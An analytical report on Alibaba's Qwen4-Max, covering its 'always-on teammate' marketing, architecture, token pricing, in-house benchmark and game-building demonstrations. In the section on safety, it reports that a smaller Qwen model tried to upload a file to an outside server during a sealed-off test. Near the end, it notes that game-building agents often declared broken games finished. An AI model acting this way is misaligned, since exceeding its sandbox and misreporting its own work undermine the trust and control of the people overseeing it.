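# Alibaba's marketing of Qwen4-Max as an always-on AI teammate

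## What Alibaba launched and what it promised

Qwen4-Max is the flagship of the Qwen family of artificial-intelligence models from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which released it on 16 November 2026. Alibaba marketed it as a colleague that accepts a project, works on it for hours or days and hands over the result. At launch, most of the evidence for this came from demonstrations of single tasks that Alibaba chose and reported itself.

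Alibaba became known for online shopping, and Bloomberg's story on the launch, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), still called it an "e-commerce giant-turned-AI player". The group also runs food delivery, maps, logistics and the workplace app DingTalk, according to Boehmer's *Alibaba Cloud, Qwen and our Group*, a slide deck from the cloud division. Alibaba's Qwen team develops the models, and Alibaba Cloud sells computing and AI services to businesses. Each wrote its own announcement of Qwen4-Max.

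The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, was barely three months old. Fortune (2026) described its August release as part of a contest in which a developer claims the lead for a new Chinese model every week. Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Max slightly outperformed Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into a prediction of what text should follow. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 71 billion of them for each token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word, and AI companies bill by the token. Qwen4-Max's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The model also accepts images and video.

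On its own, a model produces an answer and stops. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. This requires a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and feeds results back to it. If the job is a sales report, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as an instruction to open a spreadsheet. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads next. The model then outputs another tool call, perhaps to run a calculation, and the loop continues until the model's output indicates that the job is complete or the harness cuts it off. A long job can take hundreds of tool calls.

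So persistence comes from the harness as much as from the model, which does nothing between calls. The same model can also run in different harnesses. VentureBeat described this as a selling point of an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3.7-Max, which developers could plug into outside tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. But a result reported in a launch announcement may not carry over to a different harness.

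Alibaba backed its claims with demonstrations and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. The Qwen team's in-house benchmark, Work360, covers office and professional tasks in 721 specialties, according to 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, and Qwen4-Max scored 52.69 on it against 47.74 for its predecessor. A benchmark gives some idea of how well a model does across a range of work, although a company that writes its own also chooses the range. A demonstration shows that something worked at least once, but outsiders can't tell how often it works unless the company also reports its failed attempts.

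### From preview to release

Alibaba began promoting Qwen4 in September, when it presented progress on the model's training at its Apsara cloud conference, according to DoNews' *阿里千问*, a running list of Qwen headlines. It opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reported the same day. The software directory TrustList's *Qwen4-Max* entry describes the preview as open only to subscribers of Alibaba's Token Plan, a prepaid allowance of model use, and closing on 25 November.

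Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available before that date, on Monday 16 November, five days into the preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). TrustList puts the release on 15 November, but the news reports from China and abroad agree on the 16th. From then on, developers no longer needed a subscription and could pay per token through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Alibaba had already moved its office product, QwenWork, to Qwen4 by 12 November, which 钛媒体 reviewed in *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？*.

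Alibaba did not publish the weights (the model's parameters) of Qwen4-Max, so customers can use it only as a service. The company had published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone can download and run. The Qwen team has promised open-weight versions of smaller Qwen4 models.

### The products that carry the model

Developers mainly get access through QwenCloud, which Alibaba Cloud introduced earlier in 2026. Its press release, which the Frankfurt exchange carried as Deutsche Börse's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, described a service for "both businesses and AI agents". People use a website, while agents use a command line and a set of "Skills" that let them rent a model from other software without a person clicking through pages.

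*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) also lists three apps: Qwen Studio for using the models directly, Qoder for programming, and QwenWork. *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (凤凰网, 2026) adds the consumer Qwen app.

QwenWork is the product closest to an AI colleague. Alibaba built it from three earlier products, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong, gave it a green octopus as a mascot, and opened a public beta on 3 August 2026, the day it released Qwen3.8-Max. *从Qwen3.8-Max与千问办公联合发布看到阿里的真实意图* (李, 2026) reports that QwenWork runs agents on the user's own computer, in the cloud and in a company's shared workspace. It already connects to DingTalk's messaging, and Alibaba plans to link it to customers' databases and workflows.

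Two details complicate the picture of these products as tireless workers. TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026) reported that the app gained scheduled tasks in August, along with an office assistant and voice calls. A scheduled task starts at a set time whether or not anyone is at the desk, which is perhaps the simplest meaning of "always-on", and the app had this feature three months before Qwen4-Max. In October, DoNews reported that nearly a hundred people were building an edition of QwenWork for online merchants, and that this edition would not be a fully automatic agent.

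### Who said what

Stan reported that the Qwen team's launch post pitched the model as an AI teammate for work, creativity and discovery. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, contains the same three nouns.

Alibaba Cloud's announcement for business customers called Qwen4-Max an "always-on AI colleague", a phrase quoted in Newzroom dot Africa's *Alibaba Cloud launches an AI built to run long, multi-tool enterprise workflows* (2026). The announcement's title promised a colleague that "plans, builds and delivers finished work". The phrase "always-on AI teammate" fairly describes what Alibaba was selling, but it combines slogans that two departments wrote for different readers.

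The phrases "around the clock" and "24/7" are harder to attribute to Alibaba. Neither appears in Newzroom dot Africa's account of the business announcement or in 凤凰网's account of the release. The closest match in coverage of Alibaba's agents is in Malaysian Business, which used "24/7 autonomous operation" to describe a different product, the JVS Agent Suite, a set of automation tools that Alibaba was selling alongside Qwen3.7-Max. When applied to Qwen4-Max, "24/7" is most likely somebody's paraphrase of "always-on" and should not count as a promise by Alibaba.

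The pitch in China was drier. *豆包工作上线“工作台”功能；阿里巴巴发布全新一代基座大模型Qwen4-Max* (陈, 2026) reports that the notice on Alibaba's official Qwen account offered developers and businesses "stable delivery" of long tasks, native vision and a million-token context window. Neither that report nor 凤凰网's mentions a teammate.

Alibaba had already presented AI as staff. At a conference in Singapore, where it unveiled Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba Cloud's main message was that AI was turning from a tool that summarises knowledge into a "digital workforce", according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference*. In November, the metaphor changed mostly in scale, from a workforce that a company manages to a teammate that works alongside one person and shares the job.

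To support its pitch of Qwen4-Max as an always-on teammate, the Qwen team showed examples of its work in 3D modelling, game development, manufacturing, finance, law, medicine and scientific research. Alibaba Cloud's pitch to businesses focused on manufacturing, science, law and finance, and also covered running Alibaba Cloud's own systems.

### Three claims inside "teammate"

The word combines three independent claims, and each launch demonstration has to be judged against all three.

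One promise is that the model finishes whole pieces of work. Alibaba Cloud put this in its title, and 杨 lists the quality of the final delivery among the things the Qwen team said it had worked to improve, along with the use of professional tools and the execution of long tasks. The model keeps this promise if someone who needed the work can use it as delivered. A count of pages, files or tool calls doesn't show that, and neither does a working first version that a specialist then has to spend a week repairing. It also matters who checked the result and what they checked it against.

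Alibaba also claims that the model works for long stretches without help, which is the most natural reading of "always-on". It made the same claim before Qwen4, when Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.7-Max once ran for 35 hours with no human intervention. For Qwen4-Max, the launch material gives a figure of 48 hours. Run length alone is a weak measure, since an agent can run for hours without making progress. A long run counts for more if the company also discloses what people set up beforehand, what they fixed afterwards and how many other runs failed.

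The agent's conduct also matters more when it works unattended, because nobody is there to stop a bad tool call. Stan reported that at the launch, Alibaba said it had kept training data on defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and had removed data that would make the model better at attacks. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures mainly address deliberate misuse and have less bearing on an agent that does something unwanted during an ordinary job. The AI company Cohere had reported such behavior in October, saying that a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment.

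The remaining claim is that the model takes direction while it works. It rests on Live Delivery, Alibaba's name for handing over an early usable version of a long task and improving it while work continues. Accounts differ on the user's role, which determines how much the feature has to do with teamwork. 凤凰网 and 杨 both say the model extends the first version in response to the user's comments. Newzroom dot Africa mentions only that improvements follow as the work goes on, which an agent could manage without any comments. If the Chinese accounts are right, the test is whether a comment halfway through changes the work as the user intended and keeps what was already good.

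Working alone and taking direction are conflicting demands on an AI teammate. A 48-hour run without intervention is no evidence that the model responds well to correction, and a website that improves over many rounds of comments is only weak evidence that the model could have produced it alone. A good human colleague does both and also knows when to stop and ask. To show that a model can do this, Alibaba would need an example in which the agent worked alone for a long time, reached a decision it shouldn't make itself, and brought it to a person.

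Alibaba qualified these claims, saying, in Newzroom dot Africa's paraphrase, that its results came from scoped demonstrations and named benchmarks and were not guarantees for other users or workflows. Such caveats are routine, but this one weakens much of the slogan's promise. In a scoped demonstration, someone has already decided what the task is, which files and tools the agent gets and what counts as done. In most offices, making those decisions is a large part of the job. The reason to want a teammate rather than a single-purpose program is that people can also give it the next task, including one nobody has tried before, and Alibaba does not guarantee its results will carry over to such tasks.

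박 went through the 16 benchmarks that the Qwen team published and found Qwen4-Max in first place on four, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 ahead on the other twelve. That is a strong result for a model at its price, but it is little evidence of whether a particular firm could leave the model to work on a project alone over a weekend. Alibaba Cloud's sales process seems to allow for this. According to Newzroom dot Africa, customers start with a pilot, and Alibaba Cloud's staff go through the terms for handling data with them beforehand.

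## How the model handles a long job and what it costs

A language model keeps no memory of a job between calls, so at every step the harness has to send back the whole record: the original request, each tool call so far and its result. By the hundredth step of a software project, the record may include dozens of files and error messages that are irrelevant to the next step, and the model reads them all again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens in total over a 100-step job and about 40 million over a 200-step job.

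Reading a long text also takes more work per token than reading a short one. Most language models relate tokens through a procedure called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into the result. A large model does many rounds of attention, and each round takes about 11 billion comparisons for a text of 150,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million.

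Memory is the other constraint. Servers store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token, and this store grows with the record. When the model writes, the servers spend much of the time fetching these numbers from memory.

The best account of how Alibaba tackled these costs is *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives the formulas and tests for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Qwen team released that model with open weights in August as a preview of the Qwen4 design. 박 lists the same components in Qwen4-Max but notes that the launch post gives no detailed formulas, so the flagship's exact settings may differ.

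### Using fewer parameters per token

Qwen4-Max is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, had 512 experts, according to the cloud-hosting company Vultr. Its router picked ten for each token, and an eleventh ran for every token.

Qwen3.8-Max was the same size but used 95 billion parameters per token. Cutting that to 71 billion saves roughly a quarter of the computation in this part of the model. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the servers have to keep all of them loaded. It also doesn't slow the growth of the record.

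### Compressing the past

In three of every four layers, Qwen4-Max uses a substitute for attention called Gated DeltaNet, which comes from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). A layer of this kind doesn't store a key and a value for each earlier token. It keeps one table of numbers, the state S, which is the same size whether the record has a thousand tokens or a million. The layer updates the state once per token:

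Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the current token, I is the identity matrix, and αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. The layer first multiplies the old state by αₜ, which weakens everything stored in it. It then looks up what the weakened state holds under the key kₜ and subtracts it from vₜ. It multiplies the difference by βₜ and adds the result to the state under the same key. The layer's output is the updated state multiplied by the token's query.

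Suppose an agent's record gives a project's budget as $40,000 and later corrects it to $50,000. If the layer only added each new value, both figures would be stored under the same key and a lookup would return a blend of them. With βₜ close to 1, the new figure replaces the old one. The replacement is rarely this clean in practice, because real keys are lists of learned numbers, not labels such as "budget". Of two earlier designs, Mamba2 fades its state and DeltaNet corrects individual entries. *Gated Delta Networks* combined the two methods and reported better results than either.

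A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a million tokens, and an agent often needs an exact file name or part number from hours earlier, so every fourth layer can still access individual tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested this mixture on small models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet with some full attention averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for full attention in every layer. Compression did no visible harm at that scale, but the benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and coding and did not include long jobs.

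The memory saving is large. Only 12 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 48 layers keep a growing store of keys and values, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), written by engineers who adapted the serving software SGLang to the model. But Qwen3.8-Max already had the same three-to-one pattern, so this part of the design gives Qwen4-Max no advantage over its predecessor.

### Picking out relevant blocks of text

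The change is in the fourth layer, where Qwen4-Max replaces Qwen3.8-Max's full attention with Qwen Sparse Attention. This method runs a low-compute search over the record, then applies ordinary attention only to the best matches.

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the layer divides the record into blocks of four tokens and averages the search keys within each block, so that a million tokens become 250,000 short summaries. For each new token i, it compares four small queries with the summary of every block b and adds up the positive matches:

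score(i, b) = Σₕ ReLU(qᵢₕ · k̄_b)

The sum runs over the four queries, k̄_b is the averaged key, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The layer keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores (2,048 tokens) and adds up to three recent tokens that don't yet fill a block. It then computes attention over those tokens, using their original keys and values. They make up about 0.2% of a million-token record.

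At that length, Qiu and colleagues measured attention running 7.6 times faster when the model reads and 4.9 times faster when it writes. These figures cover only the attention step, so the model as a whole speeds up by less. The search still gets slower as the record grows, because the model compares each new token with every block. Sparse attention saves no memory because, as LMSYS pointed out, the servers keep all the original keys and values, plus a small index.

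The obvious risk is that the search misses a block that matters. Qiu and colleagues checked for this with MRCR, a test in which a long text contains several near-identical passages and the model has to retrieve a particular one. These are the scores of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with eight such passages:

| Length of text in tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
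| 256,000 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| 512,000 | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |

The sparse version scored about a point lower on the shorter texts and higher on the longer ones. More importantly for long jobs, both versions' scores collapsed beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of the texts used to train the sparse layers. On RULER, another retrieval test, the sparse version still scored 93.0 on texts of more than 512,000 tokens. So the smaller model could accept a million tokens, but how well it could use them depended heavily on the task. Qwen4-Max has about twelve times as many active parameters and may do much better, but anyone planning to fill its context window would want to see its results on the same test.

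*LOCKS* (2026), a paper on a rival way of selecting tokens, provides some outside evidence on the search itself. It cut the number of tokens that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's sparse layers could select while the model was writing. With 512 tokens instead of 2,048, the model still solved 86.7% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, and with 64 it solved 66.7%. The search evidently finds most of what such problems need. But *LOCKS* ran each problem only once, and a competition problem is much tidier than an agent's record of a week's files.

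### Wider paths and lookup tables

The two remaining changes are mainly meant to improve quality. In a conventional network, each layer adds its output to a single list of numbers, the residual stream, which all later layers read. Later additions can obscure what an early layer contributed. Qwen4-Max keeps four such streams. Before each component of a layer, one set of gates controls how much the component reads from each stream, and afterwards another set controls how much of its output is added to each.

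Qiu and colleagues found that widening the stream in this way raised a small model's average benchmark score from 50.9 to 54.7. They traced the paths inside such models and found that one stream carried information from the earliest layers across ten or more later ones, while the other three mostly carried it between nearby layers. The extra streams increase the amount of data to move, so the team tried reading only two of the four at a time. This did no apparent harm until late in training, when quality clearly dropped, so they kept all four and stored the numbers at lower precision.

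The gates also made training more stable. In a stress test at four times the best learning rate, the older design had sudden jumps in error on 183 of every 10,000 steps. The new design, which also used a different training algorithm, had none. According to 박, the Qwen team said it pretrained Qwen4-Max without any such jumps.

The 328 billion further parameters are in N-gram embeddings, a huge table of learned numbers for short runs of consecutive tokens, called N-grams. For each token, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses that token and the one or two before it to look up 16 rows of the table, then feeds them into its second layer. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, likened the table to a cache of frequent calculations. Like a cache, the table is fast to look things up in, but training fixes its contents and nothing from the user's job goes into it.

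A lookup takes almost no computation, and the table can sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on its AI chips. When LMSYS moved the smaller model's table there, the space left on the chips for users' records grew by 79%, from 1.84 million to 3.28 million tokens, with practically no loss of speed. Adding the table to a small model improved quality modestly, raising its average test score from 45.4 to 47.9, but scores showed no clear improvement when the team removed experts to make room for the table.

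Alibaba has not released Qwen4-Max's weights or said how much text it trained on. The chart of its training progress runs from 0 to 100% without a token count, as 박 noticed. The Qwen team reported that, before fine-tuning, the model predicted text in four subject areas better than its predecessor, needing about 5 to 13% fewer bits per byte. Such gains may not translate into higher benchmark scores. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, enlarging the N-gram table kept improving prediction after benchmark scores had levelled off.

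### Early drafts and changes of direction

A cheaper long run can still go wrong for hours before anyone looks at it. Live Delivery is meant to give users an early version of the work, which should shorten that wait. Alibaba released the feature as an open-source add-on, Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin. Deutscher, TechNode and the Chinese accounts all report that users can give feedback as the work proceeds.

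For example, an agent building a hotel's website might first deliver a plain page with the room types and a working booking form, then start on photographs and translations. If the owner tries the first version and writes that the hotel no longer accepts single-night bookings, the harness adds this comment to the record, and the model reads it with the rest of the record at the next step.

The hard part is then to change everything the comment affects and leave the rest alone. The original instruction is still in the record, and so are the booking form and perhaps three translated pages that mention single nights. Revising them all is partly a test of the retrieval described above, since the agent has to find each one.

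The approach suits jobs where a partial result is useful, such as building a website. It suits legal reviews less well, because a reader could mistake half a review for the whole and be misled. An early draft may also commit the agent to a structure it should have abandoned. The add-on is open source, so outsiders could measure its value by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it.

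### What a long job costs

Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Cached input, the part of the record that the model processed in an earlier step, costs $0.075 per million, a twentieth of the full input price. This price matters most for long jobs because an agent rereads the same record hundreds of times.

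In a hypothetical job, an agent takes 400 steps, and at each step the model rereads 150,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In total, it reads 60 million tokens and writes 400,000.

| | Input at full price | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $90.00 | none | $1.80 | $91.80 |
| 95% of input cached | $4.50 | $4.28 | $1.80 | $10.58 |

The lower total leaves out the charge for putting text into the cache and the possibility that the cache will expire. According to TrustList, Alibaba charges $1.875 per million tokens to cache text for five minutes and $3 to cache it for an hour. If these rates replace the ordinary input price for new text, the job costs about $11.70 with the five-minute cache and $15.08 with the one-hour cache. If an agent waits ten minutes for a simulation to finish, the five-minute cache could expire, and processing the whole record at the next step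 would then cost full price, about 23 cents instead of 2.

The estimate also omits the reasoning that Qwen4-Max writes out by default before it answers, which Alibaba bills as output. If each step produced 5,000 tokens of output instead of 1,000, the cached job would cost $17.78, and output would make up half of that.

ModelIndex.ai lists Qwen3.8-Max at $2.00 for input and $6.00 for output. 박 reports that the price of cached input fell by 70%, which implies an earlier price of $0.25. At those earlier prices, the cached job would have cost $22.65, so the new prices alone cut the bill by 53%. Without caching, they would have cut it by 25%.

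Live Delivery could matter more than either discount. If a user sees from an early draft at step 50 that the agent has misread the brief, they can stop the job after spending about $1.32 at the cached rate. If they find out at step 400, they will have spent the full $10.58 and will still have to start the job again.

### Work360

Alibaba's main evidence that Qwen4-Max does office work better and more cheaply is the Work360 benchmark, on which the model scored 52.69 and its predecessor 47.74. The Qwen team grouped the benchmark's 721 specialties into 182 subfields and 26 fields.

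Users can choose how much reasoning Qwen4-Max does. 杨 reports that, at equal performance, it also needed about 24% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max at the Xhigh setting and 35% fewer at High. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding challenges, the savings were 48% and 49%. Alibaba ran both tests, but it did not write Terminal-Bench, so the savings there are harder to attribute to Alibaba choosing tasks that favored its model.

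The average cost of a Work360 task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%, according to 박. Newzroom dot Africa reported that Alibaba Cloud told its business customers the fall was about 58%. 杨's article gives "more than 60%" in the headline and 58% in the text.

The two figures come from calculations in different currencies. In yuan, the average cost fell 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16. Converting at a single exchange rate would not change the percentage, but the old costs imply 6.0 yuan to the dollar and the new ones about 6.7. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba used separate price lists for China and abroad and cut its foreign prices more. It does charge different prices by region, since TrustList gives the input price in Beijing as $1.413.

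Much of the saving comes from those price cuts. If the 24 to 35% reduction applies to all billed tokens, the average price per token must also have fallen by 42 to 50% to bring the cost down to $1.67. Alibaba can raise its prices again, but the model would still use fewer tokens.

An in-house benchmark is a reasonable way to compare two models from the same company. Both attempted the same tasks, and any quirks in the task selection or marking probably affected both. The five-point gain is therefore decent evidence of progress, though the team could have tuned the newer model towards tasks it had written.

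The score is much weaker evidence about what a customer would get. It is a single average over 721 specialties, so the model could produce excellent spreadsheets and unusable contracts and still get the same score. A score of 52.69 could also mean either that the model finished about half the tasks properly or that it did about half of each one. A colleague could use some of the work as delivered only in the first case.

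Judging by the cost figures, most Work360 tasks also seem fairly short. At the cached rate in the example above, $1.67 pays for about 63 steps, less than a sixth of the 400-step job. The benchmark may be a fair test of an afternoon's assignment, but it provides little evidence about whether Qwen4-Max can manage a project for days without losing track of the goal.

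## Building games in Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot

Most Work360 tasks seem to be short, but even a small game takes a long time to build and has many parts that must work together. Alibaba showed three games at the launch of Qwen4-Max, including *Meow of Magic*, to support its claim that the model can work in game engines such as Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot.

### What the engine leaves to the developer

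A game engine is software that handles tasks common to most games, such as drawing the scene, playing sounds and reading the controls. *GameDevBench* (2026), an early test of AI agents on game development, says that Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot each provide an engine and an editor, the program developers use to put a game together. Epic Games' website for Unreal Engine advertises lighting that reacts to changes in the scene, character animation, sound design and multiplayer support.

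The developer still has to make the game itself. 爱范儿's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026) lists the parts of a simple shooter, which needs a 3D scene, a camera that follows the mouse, weapons, enemies and obstacles. When the player fires, the program has to calculate the bullet's path, check whether it hit an enemy, reduce that enemy's health, play an animation and update the score. It also has to control how enemies find the player and when and where the next wave appears.

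Each of these parts can work on its own while the game as a whole fails. If the camera turns but the character's heading doesn't, the player slides sideways. If nothing registers the collision between bullet and enemy, the gun flashes but does no damage. Faults like these appear only when someone plays the game, and some appear late, such as a final level that never loads or a saved game that won't reopen.

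Creating a game's visuals is a separate job. *Magpie*, a paper on a system that uses AI to draw a game's images as the game runs, says the work behind conventional game graphics includes modeling, materials, animation, lighting, effects and making it all run fast enough.

The choice of engine partly determines how easily an agent can do this work. Godot stores scenes as text and runs from the command line, so an agent can edit a level much as it edits code. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents make complete 2D games, uses Godot partly for this reason. Unity and Unreal Engine depend more on their editors, and Unreal keeps much of a game in binary files, which a language model can't usefully edit as text. To change those files, an agent needs tools that operate the editor.

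### The loop Alibaba showed

In Alibaba's demonstration, Qwen4-Max writes code and builds scenes in the engine, then runs the game and examines the picture. If the camera, animation, lighting or effects look wrong, it changes the code or the scene and runs the game again.

This needs vision because many faults produce no error message. If the model places the camera inside a wall, the code still compiles and the log shows no errors, but the player sees a grey screen. A text-only model would have to work out the mistake from coordinates, whereas a model with vision can see it in a screenshot. Qwen4-Max accepts images as well as text, so it can both examine the screenshot and write the fix.

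Alibaba said that in a similar earlier test, its in-house benchmark RecreationBench, Qwen3.8-Max had rebuilt applications from scratch without internet access or the original code. The model could only operate the running application and see how it responded.

The four kinds of fault in Alibaba's description are all visible on screen, but a screenshot can't show that a key opens the wrong door or that the score resets after a pause. The agent can find some faults only by comparing the picture with the game's internal records. *From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trap that goes off on floor that looks safe. The floor may look fine and the trap may work, but the combination is unfair to the player.

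### What is missing from the three games

Alibaba's three games show that Qwen4-Max, in an unspecified setup, produced something good enough to film. To judge them as finished work, a studio would want to know which engine each game used, how long it takes to play through and whether the model made the artwork or started with a library. It would also want to know how long the model ran, how often people corrected it and how many attempts were abandoned. Press coverage doesn't provide these details. 华龙网's *一句话生成游戏场景、52分钟渲染出3D短片！大语言模型正集体“越界”物理世界* (2026) reports that Alibaba extended the model's work in Blender, a 3D modeling program, to game development, but it doesn't name an engine or say how long the model ran on the games.

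Such details can change how a demonstration looks. A smooth video presented *Neon Palms*, a 3D city that players can drive around, as the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 爱范儿 found in the public record that the project ran from 26 to 28 September and took 69 agent runs in eleven rounds, with up to six agents working at once. The agents processed about 4.07 billion tokens, mostly cached input, at an estimated cost of $1,512. The video showed a version with later visual fixes and a special display mode, while the benchmark entry still recorded many errors.

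That is still very cheap for a drivable city. At Alibaba's prices for Qwen4-Max, the same tokens would cost about $320 if the cache covered all the input and $610 if it covered 95%. But Qwen4-Max might need far more tokens to reach the same result, or might never reach it. Nobody outside Alibaba can make the comparison without similar records for *Meow of Magic* and the other two games.

There are few independent accounts of using the released model in a game engine. 华龙网 quotes a post by a programmer outside China, who wrote that Qwen4-Max works natively with a game engine and, from one prompt, builds the scene, assets and logic and polishes the result. The post agrees with Alibaba's claim but adds little to it, because the programmer doesn't say whether anyone could finish the game or what needed repair.

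### Games in a browser

Suppose a user asks the model to make a browser-based brick-breaker, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out rows of blocks. The game gets stuck on its loading screen but works after one correction.

Anyone who opened the game would see the fault immediately, though a hobbyist would probably be delighted that it needed only one correction. Either the setup gave the model no way to run the game, or the model delivered it without a successful test. Alibaba's loop should catch this kind of mistake if the harness lets the model run the game.

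Even a working brick-breaker would be weak evidence that the model can build games in Unreal Engine. The browser already handles graphics, sound and input, and the whole game can fit in one text file. The model doesn't have to import artwork, operate an editor or wait for a long compile. As 爱范儿 points out, the internet is also full of browser-game code and tutorials, and familiar genres have ready-made rules. A model can put together a brick-breaker largely from patterns in its training data.

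Most of the games that users made in the first days were of this kind. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) collects several examples, including a 3D shooter in a single file, a flight simulator with cinematic replays and a game about a cycling pelican that picks up items along a seaside boardwalk. One user found the released model better than the preview at building 3D scenes, with fewer gaps between small parts. These games are more ambitious than a brick-breaker and suggest that the model handles 3D space well, but they don't show whether it can navigate a large Unreal project.

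新智元's *阿里新一代大模型曝光，全球开发者抢测Qwen4* (2026) is the most enthusiastic account but says the least about play. 新智元 connected the preview to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and got *灰烬地城* ("Ashen Dungeon"), in which a cloaked explorer carries a torch through stone rooms. The review praises the warm light, the cut-away walls and the counters for keys and chests. It says the picture made the reviewers want to take the keyboard and look around the next corner, but it doesn't describe what was there.

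### How often agents finish a game

Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to measure what such videos leave out. *CraftBench-UE* (2026) sets 70 small tasks in Unreal Engine and checks the code, the running game and the saved files without using an AI model as judge. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives 247 tasks from 41 working Godot games, including 83 repairs of deliberately planted faults and the transfer of games from Godot to Unity. Claude Opus 5 did best of six models on every type of task, but the best score for building a game from a short brief was 50.38 out of 100.

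The test closest to Alibaba's claim is Dong and colleagues' CEGame-Bench, which has ten tasks each for Defold, Godot, Roblox Studio, Unity and Unreal Engine. The agent gets an empty project with licensed artwork, a manual for the engine's tools and a design document setting out the levels and rules. It has an hour to build the whole game.

An automatic evaluator plays each game with the same controls as a player. Every game must expose certain facts about its state, such as how many dashes the player has left. If a dash uses one charge according to the document, the evaluator performs a dash and checks that the number falls by one. It also tries forbidden actions, restarts the game, and closes and reopens it to check whether the save is still there. These checks are worth 90 points. An AI model awards up to 10 more for presentation, based on screenshots.

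Dong and colleagues tested six models in four harnesses, for a total of 1,050 runs. Almost every setup could produce a project that compiled and loaded its first scene. The evaluator reached the ending in only 16% of runs, and only 4% produced a game that also saved properly and passed every critical check. These are average scores out of 90 for some of the setups:

| Model and harness | Godot | Unity | Unreal Engine | All five engines |
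|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49.8 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 21.5 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 21.4 | 60.5 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 35.4 | 48.1 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 14.5 | 55.7 | 34.5 | 26.8 |

No Qwen model was tested, and several of the tested models already have successors, so the table gives no direct estimate for Qwen4-Max. It does show that a model's performance in one engine is a poor guide to its performance in another. Claude Opus 5 did respectably in Unity but poorly in Unreal Engine. A successful Unity demonstration would therefore be weak evidence of how well Qwen4-Max works in Unreal.

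Each engine had its own ten games, so part of the difference between columns could come from the games. To separate the engine's effect from the games' effect, Dong and colleagues had agents rebuild the same games in different engines. On average, scores were 21.5 points higher in Unreal and 10.4 points higher in Unity than in Godot. This is surprising, because Unreal and Unity are harder for an agent to operate. Agents probably scored higher because those engines check more before the game runs, so many mistakes show up as error messages. Kimi Code, which never played or viewed its games, got none running in Defold but did fairly well in Unity.

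Weak and strong agents also failed differently. The weakest left much of the game unbuilt. Mid-level agents built it, but its rules broke during play. The best agents' games worked until the player restarted or reopened them, a failure that a short video would be very unlikely to show.

About nine in ten runs ended before the hour was up, usually because the agent had declared the game finished. No setup used more than 13.3% of its steps to play or view the game. Longer runs didn't do better, and no game whose runs averaged more than 200 steps reached 40 points. This doesn't prove that persistence is useless, since harder games probably take more steps. But being always on doesn't help an agent that mistakes a broken game for a finished one.

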